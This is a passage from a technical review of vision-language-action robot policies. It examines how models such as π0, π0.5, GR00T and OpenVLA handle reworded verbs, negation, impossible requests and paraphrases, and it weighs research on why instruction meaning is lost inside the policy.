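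Instructions that asked for a new action succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. Gao and colleagues counted only successes, so in the failed trials the robot may have tried to rotate the knife and failed, or it may have put the knife on the plate. Only the second would show that the policy ignored the verb. The policies could follow at least one new instruction in the same scene, "put carrot in sink", which succeeded in 13 of 15 trials, but that instruction keeps the familiar verb "put".

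Replacing the noun lowered success more than rewording the verb. On the carrot and knife tasks, π0 succeeded in all 10 trials with the verb reworded to "lift and place", but in 2 of 10 when a colour description replaced the object's name, and in 1 of 10 with both changes. π0 may rely mainly on nouns, but it could also have had trouble matching the colours to the objects.

The benchmark includes one test of a familiar verb with a different object, "flip cup upright which is in sink". OpenVLA and π0 each succeeded in 3 of 5 trials and MiniVLA in none. But the cup replaced the pot in the scene, so a policy could succeed by flipping whatever stood there, without combining "flip" with "cup".

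### Opening, closing and the state of the drawer

Opposite verbs can test whether a policy follows the instruction, because the object stays the same and the required movement reverses, but the scene often reveals which verb applies. A fully closed drawer can only be opened and a fully open one can only be closed, so a policy that ignores the instruction could choose correctly every time. To prevent this, the drawer has to start half open, and the policy has to receive both instructions from that position.

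LIBERO-Goal can't test opposite verbs without changes. None of its ten goals is met at the start of a trial, so the middle drawer is closed and the stove is off. "Turn off the stove" would already be satisfied, so the correct response would be to do nothing. A policy that turned the stove on might be ignoring "off", or it might be unable to stay still, which is a known problem for these policies.

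Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *LA4VLA* by testing short movements in opposite directions. They trained a small VLA on instructions such as "move upward to approach the target" and "move downward to approach the target". They then kept the instruction and the robot's state fixed while changing the camera image, and compared the start and end points of each movement the policy predicted.

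One measure is the share of predictions that ended on the instructed side of the starting point. Choosing a direction at random would give 50%. The other is the cosine between the predicted displacement d̂ and the demonstrated one d:

cos(d̂, d) = (d̂ · d) / (‖d̂‖ ‖d‖)

It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

| Image given with the instruction | Moved to the instructed side | Average cosine |
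|---|---|---|
| The one paired with it in the data | 98% | 0.95 |
| None (masked) | 63% | 0.16 |
| Another image from the same scene | 66% | 0.37 |
| One from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 |

The policy appears to understand "up" and "down" almost perfectly when it has the matching image, but does only slightly better than chance without it. Lin and colleagues conclude that the policy relies on the image rather than on a robust link between words and movement. As with the stove, the policy had little need to learn the verb phrase during training, because the image already showed the direction.

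In the last row, the policy moved to the instructed side in 35% of trials. A policy that followed the image alone would have done so in about 2%, because the image pointed the other way. The difference suggests that the words still had some influence or that the contradictory input produced confused movements, and the average cosine near zero is consistent with either. Masked and mismatched images are also unusual inputs, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with language. The test covers one policy with 100 cases per condition, and it measures predicted movements, not completed tasks.

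As a remedy, Lin and colleagues cut existing demonstrations into short segments and labelled each with a low-level instruction. They then trained a policy on the segments without the images, so it had to use the instruction and the robot's state. Mixing this training with ordinary VLA training raised average success on physical tasks by 45 points over a policy with no such pretraining. But these were ordinary tasks, so the gain does not show that the policy now obeys an opposite verb.

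### "The cube on the plate" and "the plate on the cube"

INT-ACT includes a different kind of reversal, in which the verb stays the same but two objects swap roles. In one task the robot puts a cube on a plate, and in another it puts a small plate on a green cube. A policy that recognised only the words "cube", "plate" and "put" would be unlikely to distinguish the two requests.

The fine-tuned π0 did respond differently to the two instructions. When asked to move the cube, it grasped the cube in 85% of trials and completed the task in 75%. When asked to move the plate, it approached the plate in 89% of trials and disturbed the cube in 6%, but it grasped the plate in 14% and never completed the task. A flat plate is harder to grip than a cube, so the policy probably chose the right object but lacked the motor skill to move it.

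This result is hard to explain by isolated keywords, but it doesn't require a full understanding of the sentence, because the policy could have learned to go for whichever object comes straight after "put". If the small plate looked different from the plate in the other task, the image could also have contributed to the choice. Giving both instructions with the same objects and layout would rule out the image as an explanation.

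### "Eat the cream cheese"

A robot arm should not attempt some requests at all. Jang and colleagues gave two versions of GR00T six instructions that combine familiar objects with actions the robot can't perform in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen:

- "eat the cream cheese"
- "cut the cream cheese in half"
- "paint the cabinet red"
- "wash the plate in the sink"
- "pour the wine into the bowl"
- "throw the bowl at the wall"

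Each version attempted each sentence from about 33 starting positions, and both moved in every trial. The version the team fine-tuned completed one of the kitchen's ten ordinary tasks in 61.0% of trials, and Nvidia's official version did so in 73.0%.

The six sentences are not equally impossible. An arm could tip the bottle over the bowl, so reaching for the bottle would be a reasonable response to "pour the wine". The sink sentence is also faulty because the kitchen has no sink. But none of the requests calls for completing a trained task such as turning on the stove, so the completions are still evidence of a fallback.

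The fallback may not come from the sentence, since the team's version completed some task about as often with an empty instruction (63.0%). The official version completed a task in only 43.5% of trials with an empty instruction, so the impossible sentences made it considerably more likely to complete one. Familiar nouns are a plausible cause. "Cream cheese" occurs in only one trained instruction, which asks the robot to put it in the bowl, so a policy triggered by nouns would put the cheese in the bowl when told to eat it.

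However, the two versions chose different tasks under the impossible instructions. If the nouns had determined both versions' choices, those choices should have matched at least for the cream cheese. Jang and colleagues do not establish why they differed. Breaking the results down by sentence and comparing them with the tasks each version does by default could show how much the nouns contributed.

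A check outside the policy could stop the arm before it moves. Jang and colleagues built one that compares the first planned movements for the given instruction with those for an empty instruction. If the difference is no larger than random variation would normally produce, the arm stays still. This worked on blank and nonsense inputs for five of six policies, but the team did not try it on impossible actions. The check only detects whether an instruction changes the movement, so an impossible one like "eat the cream cheese" could pass because the words "cream cheese" affect the arm.

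### Is a failed trial a refusal?

In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested impossible requests on a larger scale. They altered the instructions for 40 LIBERO tasks so that the request contradicted itself, named something absent, described a false spatial relation or asked for something physically impossible. They ran eight VLAs on these instructions and compared each trial with one that had the same starting position but used the original instruction.

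In the physically impossible group, the objects are present but the requested action, object or destination makes the task unworkable. The policies still completed the original task in 16.5% to 68.0% of these trials (59.0% for π0.5 and 50.0% for GR00T), compared with 81.0% to 98.9% when the instruction was valid. Hou and colleagues don't report a separate score for changed verbs. At least 30 of the 40 tasks come from outside LIBERO-Goal, so the policies may have inferred the task from the scene in many of the completed trials.

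For the trials in which the robot did not complete the original task, the team measured how far it still pursued the old target. Let d₀ be the hand's distance from the target at the start and d_min its smallest distance during the trial. The target approach ratio is

(d₀ − d_min with the impossible instruction) / (d₀ − d_min with the valid instruction)

with values limited to between 0 and 1. In an invented example, a hand that starts 30 centimetres away comes within 2 centimetres under the valid instruction and 9 under the impossible one. The ratio is 21/28, or 0.75.

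Hou and colleagues then selected the pairs in which the policy completed the task with the valid instruction but not with the altered one. Across all four kinds of conflict, the average approach ratio in these pairs was between 0.59 and 0.74, depending on the policy, and the size of the arm's movements fell by only 13% to 37%. Most of these policies therefore kept moving, often towards the old target, so a low completion rate would be a poor measure of refusal. The trials varied widely, and in some the policy may have changed course.

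When the verb changes, though, approaching the old target can be correct. A robot told to "rotate the bowl" instead of "lift the bowl" still has to go to the bowl, and its path may be the same until it makes contact. The approach ratio shows that the robot did not refuse, but not whether it was attempting the new action or starting the old one.

The team also added a request before the instruction to check whether the task was valid and stop if it wasn't. With OpenVLA, this lowered completion of the original task by 5.4 points when the altered instruction contradicted the scene or itself, but by 20.2 points when the instruction was valid. For π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, the drops were 20.8 and 38.8 points. In both policies, the request disrupted valid tasks more than it prevented impossible ones.

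## Where the meaning is lost inside the policy

If a robot is told to put any bowl except the steel one into the microwave and it picks up the steel bowl, we can see that something went wrong but not where in the policy it went wrong. Researchers have offered three explanations.

The backbone may never have learned what the instruction means, in which case robot training can't pass that meaning on to the policy. Captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture, so training on them does little to teach a model what "not" means.

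Robot training may instead have weakened the backbone's ability to interpret language. Fine-tuning adjusts up to billions of weights to predict arm movements from a handful of sentences, and the loss has no term that preserves the backbone's ability to interpret other sentences.

The network may also retain the instruction's meaning without using it to choose actions. The part that moves the arm learns to use whatever predicts the demonstrations most easily, which may be the scene or the particular pattern of numbers that a canonical instruction produces.

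| Explanation | Untouched backbone, asked about the sentence | Backbone after robot training | Effect of freezing the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never understood | Wrong | Wrong | None |
| Eroded | Right | Wrong | Large improvement |
| Present but not in control | Right | Right, if researchers can read its internal state | Little or none |

More than one of these can be true, and the answer may be different for "not" than for "cooker".

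### Do vision-language models understand "not"?

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark with two kinds of task. In one, a model searches for images that contain some things and lack others. In the other, it picks the correct description of an image from options that differ only in what they affirm or deny. To write the descriptions, the team started with objects known to be in an image and used a language model to propose others that might have been there. If the dataset did not already list the objects in its images, an object detector checked that the proposed ones were absent. Li and colleagues, who built NegaBench, summarise the results as showing that current models struggle to tell content they should keep from content they should exclude.

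*NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models on negated multiple-choice questions and also found serious weaknesses. Performance first fell and then rose as models got larger, so a somewhat bigger backbone could be worse at negation.

These benchmarks are only a rough guide to how robot policies handle negation. NegBench focuses on models that encode the picture and the sentence separately and then compare the results, whereas the backbone of a VLA processes both together in a language model. In NegVQA, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, which a robot doesn't have.

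Li and colleagues call the backbone a key source of the failures with negation, but the evidence from their own benchmark is mixed. Qwen3-VL-2B, the small model that rewrote instructions for π0.5, handled excluded attributes such as colours well but comparisons badly. An ordinary vision-language model can therefore interpret some exclusions that π0.5 gets wrong, although Qwen3-VL-2B is not π0.5's backbone. NegaAlign's success doesn't settle whether the backbone is at fault either. Its researchers specified which instructions each negated sentence permits, so the added layers could have learned something that the backbone lacked.

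Lack of understanding is a poor explanation for failures on synonyms. When Kurihara and Sunamoto questioned the model that GR00T's backbone comes from, it almost always chose the right bowl, but GR00T failed some trials that used the same words.

### Questions for the untouched PaliGemma

To look for signs that robot training erodes a model's understanding of instructions, Fang and colleagues tested PaliGemma, the backbone of π0, before any such training. They gave it the first camera image of a task with an altered instruction and prompted it to describe the task in a short sentence. The examples came from the carrot and spoon tasks in INT-ACT.

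PaliGemma often just repeated the instruction, so it was hard to tell whether it had understood. The team then asked it direct questions about the object descriptions and common-sense hints, and it answered most of them well. In one scene, the instruction called the carrot a rabbit's favourite vegetable while a toy bunny lay on the table. PaliGemma correctly identified the carrot, but the fine-tuned π0 often moved the wrong object.

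This evidence consists of a few examples rather than a success rate, and none of the direct questions concerned negation. It also compares answering a question with moving an arm. Testing whether robot training erodes the backbone's knowledge would mean asking it the same questions after that training, because a policy can fail to use knowledge it still has.

Erosion explains the other INT-ACT results better for verbs than for negation. The "scratch" version of π0, which had seen much less robot data than the fine-tuned version, kept almost all of its intention rate with unusual verbs, while the fine-tuned version did not. But the two versions also represent the robot's state and actions differently, and Fang and colleagues found that changing this representation alone improved performance. Magma, which trains on vision-language data alongside robot data, succeeded almost as often with unusual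 verbs but only about half as often with negation, partly because of the orange in the juice task.

### Protecting what the backbone knows

If robot training erodes useful knowledge, protecting the backbone should make a policy less sensitive to wording. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, tried this with three changes to OpenVLA and π0:

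- Two image encoders work side by side. Training changes one and leaves the other frozen.
- The model writes each movement as ordinary digits instead of using OpenVLA's movement bins or π0's flow matching, so a shift of 0.0312 comes out as the characters of that number.
- Half of the training data consists of vision-language examples, such as captions and questions about where things are.

They then tested the policies in SimplerEnv with synonymous instructions written by GPT-4, such as "grasp the can" or "get the can". In the table, "paraphrase training" means that the policy was trained on other rewordings of the tasks, while the modified versions were trained without them.

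| Policy | Pick up can, original | Pick up can, reworded | Move object near another, original | Move object near another, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 36.7% | 12.1% | 60.0% | 42.1% |
| OpenVLA, paraphrase training | 30.6% | 38.9% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| OpenVLA, digits and mixed data | 78.3% | 62.5% | 80.3% | 82.1% |
| OpenVLA, all three changes | 90.3% | 84.5% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| π0, paraphrase training | 84.3% | 42.2% | 78.5% | 58.2% |
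| π0, all three changes | 83.4% | 55.4% | 84.7% | 63.3% |

OpenVLA became much less sensitive to wording without being trained on any paraphrases, as the erosion explanation predicts. The modified models also did better on ordinary questions about images, so they had kept more of their earlier abilities.

However, the changes more than doubled OpenVLA's success on the can task with the original wording, and a policy that is better at a task may simply handle unfamiliar input better. The frozen encoder processes only images, yet adding it cut the loss from rewording on the can task from 15.8 to 5.8 points, which preserved knowledge of words can't explain. π0 still lost 28 points on the can task with all three changes, so either a lot of erosion remained or something else was wrong.

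### Freezing the backbone of π0.5

A more direct test is to freeze the backbone during fine-tuning. When Kim and colleagues did this with π0.5, training only the action module, success on the *LIBERO-Para* paraphrases was 39.1%, compared with 71.4% for the fully trained version. If fine-tuning had caused the weakness by damaging the backbone, the frozen version should have scored higher.

But the frozen version's success rate was already 19 points lower with the original wording. When the wording changed, it kept about half of that lower rate, while the other version kept 73% of its own. This larger relative drop still doesn't show that the frozen version interpreted language less well. An action module that barely works on familiar input may fail when the input changes slightly, however well the backbone represents the sentence's meaning.

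Kim and colleagues suggest that the frozen backbone may sometimes have identified the task correctly while the action module carried it out badly. With the frozen backbone, the arm stayed close to the normal path but failed in 12.5% of paraphrased trials, compared with 2.4% for the fully trained version. However, the frozen version also left the normal path more often (48.4% of trials against 26.2%), and poor execution is a less convincing explanation for those departures.

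The comparison is also limited because Kim and colleagues froze the backbone as it was in the released π0.5, which had already been through extensive robot training. Any damage from that stage was present in both versions, so the comparison tests only whether the last and smallest round of training causes the damage.

Freezing the backbone doesn't always lead to such a low score, either. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, also froze the backbone of π0.5 and trained a new action module from scratch. Their version succeeded in 91.0% of trials with the original wording and 75.6% with paraphrases. Doubling the training raised success with the original wording to 96.0% but barely changed success with paraphrases. They also gave the policy a second text encoder, but it contributed little, since success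 was still 74.0% when that encoder received the wrong instruction. The two studies may have frozen different weights, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

Tests of smaller policies make erosion look less important as a cause of failure on paraphrases. SmolVLA's training leaves the text part of its backbone frozen, yet in Yin and Zhang's tests its success rate fell from 72.0% with the original wording to 4.5% with paraphrases. VLA-Adapter changes its backbone very little and still lost 51 points. Training can't have eroded SmolVLA's frozen text weights, so the problem in these policies must lie in how the backbone represents unfamiliar wording or in how the rest of the policy uses that representation.

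### How the words reach the arm

Inside a VLA, information moves between the instruction, the image patches and the action module through attention. In each layer, every position collects information from the other positions it has access to. An instruction can therefore affect the arm by two routes. The action module can attend to the words directly, or it can attend to image patches that have already attended to the words.

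Li and colleagues closed one route at a time. They compared the actions that a policy produced for a permitted instruction and an excluded one, such as those naming the hamburger and the chips, and measured how much of the difference remained:

separation = (difference between the two actions with a route closed) / (difference with both routes open)

In this policy, the words affect the arm almost entirely by changing how the backbone represents the image. The separation between the two instructions stayed near 1 in the deeper layers when the action module couldn't attend to the words. It fell to about zero when the image patches couldn't, and the policy no longer distinguished the instructions.

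But both instructions in each pair are affirmative, so the experiment shows the path by which an ordinary object name influences the arm's movements but doesn't show where the policy loses the word "not".

Li and colleagues also measured where in the picture the two instructions made a difference. The difference was almost absent in early layers, concentrated on the objects that mattered in middle layers, and spread into the background in late layers. This matches NegaAlign's results, where success on negated instructions was highest with the added layers in the middle, about three points lower with them early on, and 26 points lower with them near the end.

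Without NegaAlign's last training step, which aligns the image patches, the success rate on negated instructions was only 21.35%, while the rate on affirmative ones stayed at 91.27%. Li and colleagues conclude that the policy's representation of the image has to be corrected as well as its representation of the sentence.

That agrees with the masking experiment, but the low score has another possible cause. The text part of the training corrects the compressed content code, and a separate component writes the correction back into the instruction's tokens. That component gets its only direct training signal from the visual alignment, so without the alignment, the tokens may never have held the right content.

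### What a probe can find

Researchers can also look for the meaning inside the network by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a fact from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds on new examples, those numbers contain the information.

Jiang and colleagues used probes to study the object swaps in which the arm kept going for the old target. They ran π0.5 and GR00T on 60 combinations of a LIBERO-Object scene and a named object, plus 36 from physical scenes, and trained the probes on the representations of the instruction's tokens. The probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly both before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had not erased that information, but the arm rarely went to the object.

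This is good evidence that information can be present without controlling the action, but the probes' task was easy because the tokens for "milk" and "ketchup" differ before the network processes them. A probe that tells them apart shows that information about the word is still present, but doesn't show that the policy has connected "milk" to the carton on the table. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the new name stayed on the tomato sauce.

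*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) similarly found that probes could identify the category of prompt with over 99% accuracy in every language-capable model tested, even though behaviour often hardly changed with the prompt. The size of the change depended on the scene. With no prompt, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on LIBERO-Object and from 92.6% to 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal. The idea that a model encodes the prompt but doesn't use it therefore works better for scenes that suggest a task by themselves. On LIBERO-Goal, the prompt clearly does affect what the arm does, and it remains to be explained why the arm responds badly to unfamiliar words.

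Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much the instruction contributes to the action module directly. For each source of information j, they added up everything that attention passes on from it, over all layers and heads, to get a vector eⱼ. The share of that source is

‖eⱼ‖ / Σₖ ‖eₖ‖

The instruction's share for π0.5 was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on a physical robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. For GR00T, it was between 12% and 23.4%. These figures may understate the influence of the words. If words act mainly by changing the image patches, as in the masking experiment, this measure counts most of their effect as visual.

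Fine-tuning did change how the representations are organised. Jiang and colleagues split them into 12 components and calculated how much of the variation in each one only the scene, or only the named object, could explain:

U(scene) = R²(scene and object) − R²(object)

U(object) = R²(scene and object) − R²(scene)

From the second layer on, fine-tuning increased the scene's share of the variation and reduced the object's share in all 12 components. This looks like a mild form of erosion, in which the named object remains readable but accounts for less of the variation. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the shift causes the failures.

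One of their behavioural tests shows that a policy can do the right task without understanding the instruction. They replaced object names in LIBERO-Goal instructions with random nouns such as "whale" or "lamp", and π0.5 still did the original task in 81.5% of trials, compared with 11.7% when the entire sentence was random. They did not replace "stove" or "wine", and the remaining words are enough to distinguish all ten tasks. For instance, "Put the whale on top of the lamp" can only have come from the instruction to put the bowl on top of the cabinet. A policy can therefore hold information that identifies the correct task even when the sentence no longer describes it.

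### Removing the effect of wording

Yin and Zhang tested whether policies given paraphrased LIBERO-Goal instructions still produced movements that matched the right task. They compared each policy's predicted next movement with those it would make in the same situation under each of the ten canonical instructions. The closest match was the right task in 94.1% of cases for π0.5, 67.5% for VLA-Adapter and 51.6% for SmolVLA, compared with 10% expected by chance.

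Yin and Zhang conclude that the policies retain the identity of the task, but SmolVLA still failed almost every paraphrased trial. A policy makes many decisions in a row, so choosing movements that fit the right task about half the time isn't enough to complete it.

They next ran VLA-Adapter with a canonical instruction and with its paraphrase under identical conditions. Just before the last block of the action module, they replaced the backbone's output for the paraphrase with its output for the canonical instruction. The success rate rose from 60% to 96%, which shows that the action module works well when it receives familiar input. They take this as proof that the correct information had survived in the backbone, but the substituted output came from the canonical instruction and so already specified the right task.

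Another of their tests avoids this problem. Yin and Zhang used eight of the ten tasks to identify 32 directions in which rewording tends to shift the backbone's output. They then removed those directions from the output for the other two tasks, which adds no information about the right answer. The difference between the movements predicted for canonical and reworded instructions fell from 0.436 to 0.228, whereas removing 32 random directions left it at 0.439. With the identified directions removed, success in 20 trials rose from 55% to 90%.

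The gain is only seven successes with one policy. Still, if removing the effect of wording makes the policy do the right task, the policy must already have contained the information about that task. Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that a policy can encode a paraphrase adequately and still fail to act on it.

### GSR and ParaVLA

Yin and Zhang traced part of the trouble to the way the backbone processes words and pictures together. When they gave VLA-Adapter's language backbone a fixed dummy image, while the rest of the policy continued to receive the real one, success on paraphrases rose from 46.8% to 61.6%. Their redesign, Grounded Semantic Re-binding (GSR), separates the two more thoroughly:

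1. T5, a language model that handles only text, encodes the instruction without the picture. Its weights stay frozen.
2. The policy's own backbone still processes the picture, but its instruction is always "perform the task".
3. A small trained layer feeds T5's output into the policy at the point where it normally combines words, image and robot state.
4. A new action module learns from the usual demonstrations, with canonical instructions only.

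| Policy | Original wording, before and after GSR | *LIBERO-Para*, before and after GSR |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2%, 98.0% | 46.8%, 70.9% |
| SmolVLA | 72.0%, 78.0% | 4.5%, 49.1% |
| π0.5 | 93.0%, 91.0% | 73.6%, 75.6% |

π0.5 is an exception to the second step. It keeps the real instruction, because its own backbone already copes fairly well with paraphrases.

For VLA-Adapter, the second step was essential. When Yin and Zhang added T5 but left the original instruction in place, success on paraphrases was 47.3%, hardly better than before. Giving the backbone a wrong instruction cut success to 5.1%, while giving T5 a wrong one cut it only to 44.0%. The policy made almost no use of T5, even though T5 was the more reliable source and was connected directly to the action module. Presumably the familiar source was sufficient for the demonstrations.

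ParaVLA has no joint backbone. T5 encodes the instruction, the image network DINOv2 encodes the picture, and only the action module combines them. ParaVLA succeeded in 92% of trials with canonical instructions and 91% with paraphrases, but that comparison used only one handwritten paraphrase per task. On all of *LIBERO-Para*, it succeeded in 72.5% of trials. Separate encoders alone don't explain its performance, because replacing T5 with the language part of SmolVLA's backbone lowered success on the handwritten paraphrases from 91% to 41%.

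Yin and Zhang also tested GSR on a physical robot, with six tasks in the same scene. It succeeded in 50% of trials with canonical instructions and 40% with paraphrases. The ordinary VLA-Adapter made the same movement whatever the instruction and never succeeded, so here GSR made the policy respond to instructions at all.

In simulation, these policies were trained on ten tasks and tested on new wordings of the same ten. A stable text encoder can help a policy recognise a task it has learned, but it doesn't supply the movements for an unfamiliar one. It could also make the policy worse at handling negation if it represents "do not turn on the stove" much like "turn on the stove". A larger image network improved ParaVLA less than it usually improves vision-language models, which may limit how far the design can scale.

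### CoBoVLA

In GSR and ParaVLA, the action module still receives a detailed representation of the sentence. CoBoVLA, from Arora and colleagues, allows only a few discrete codes through:

1. A text encoder turns each step of the instruction into six codes, each chosen from a list of 32. The codes come from training on pairs of paraphrases, in which the codes for one sentence have to predict the codes for the other.
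2. A planner combines these codes with the camera images and the robot's state. It predicts the next three action codes, which stand for short stretches of movement such as closing the gripper or lifting an object.
3. An actor turns the action codes and images into motor commands. It receives neither the words nor the codes from the text encoder.

Two wordings with the same codes therefore have the same effect on the planner and actor. A synonym either changes a code or leaves it the same, whereas any synonym can slightly shift a continuous representation.

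CoBoVLA succeeded in 81.1% of the *LIBERO-Para* trials, compared with 91.4% with the standard instructions. The text encoder produced the right codes for 84.5% of the paraphrases. With the right codes, the policy succeeded in 91.0% of trials, about as often as with the standard instructions. With wrong codes it succeeded in 27.2%, but the outcome depended on the error. Codes for another trained task always led to failure, codes that matched no trained task led to success in 32.9% of trials, and an unnecessary step after the right codes never caused a failure.

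Arora and colleagues estimated the success rate with perfect codes by replacing the result of each miscoded trial with the result for the same task and starting position under the standard instruction. The estimate was 91.3%, so nearly all of the loss from paraphrasing arises in the text encoder, and the remaining failures in CoBoVLA are failures of understanding. This is weak evidence about larger VLAs, because CoBoVLA's text encoder has only 38 million parameters and its later stages cannot react to wording by design.

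Unlike GSR, CoBoVLA was trained on paraphrases. A language model wrote 27,222 of them, and the team removed the 74 that also appear in *LIBERO-Para*. To find out how much this data contributed, they fine-tuned SmolVLA on the same sentences. On a sample of 200 paraphrased trials, SmolVLA's success rate rose from 8% to 36.5%, but its rate on standard instructions fell from 83% to 67%. CoBoVLA scored 78.5% on the same sample, so the paraphrases alone don't explain its performance.

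The benefit of using discrete codes is less clear. When the planner received the text encoder's output before rounding to the nearest code, success fell from 77% to 65.5% on paraphrases and from 93% to 82% on standard instructions. The codes seem to make control more reliable in general, not especially for new wordings, but the team trained each version only once.

When CoBoVLA was told to do two tasks it already knew in sequence, it completed both in 78 of 160 trials. Its text encoder identified the right steps in the right order in 138, even though some instructions mentioned the second step first. SmolVLA did not complete the first step in any of its 80 trials. CoBoVLA's planner had no demonstrations of two-step tasks, but the team tuned its signal for ending a step on recorded runs of the same task pairs, and a scripted movement returned the arm to its starting position between steps.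 The second step often undid the first. When the robot had to open a drawer and then move an object, it opened the drawer in all 20 trials but closed it again in 18.

A single new task is harder, because the planner has learned to act only on the codes for the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a much simpler system might do as well on *LIBERO-Para* by finding the closest of the ten original instructions and passing it to a strong existing policy. They haven't tested this, so CoBoVLA's score may reflect an ability to sort sentences into ten groups. "Do not turn on the stove" fits none of those groups, and no demonstration has taught the planner a code for leaving the stove alone.
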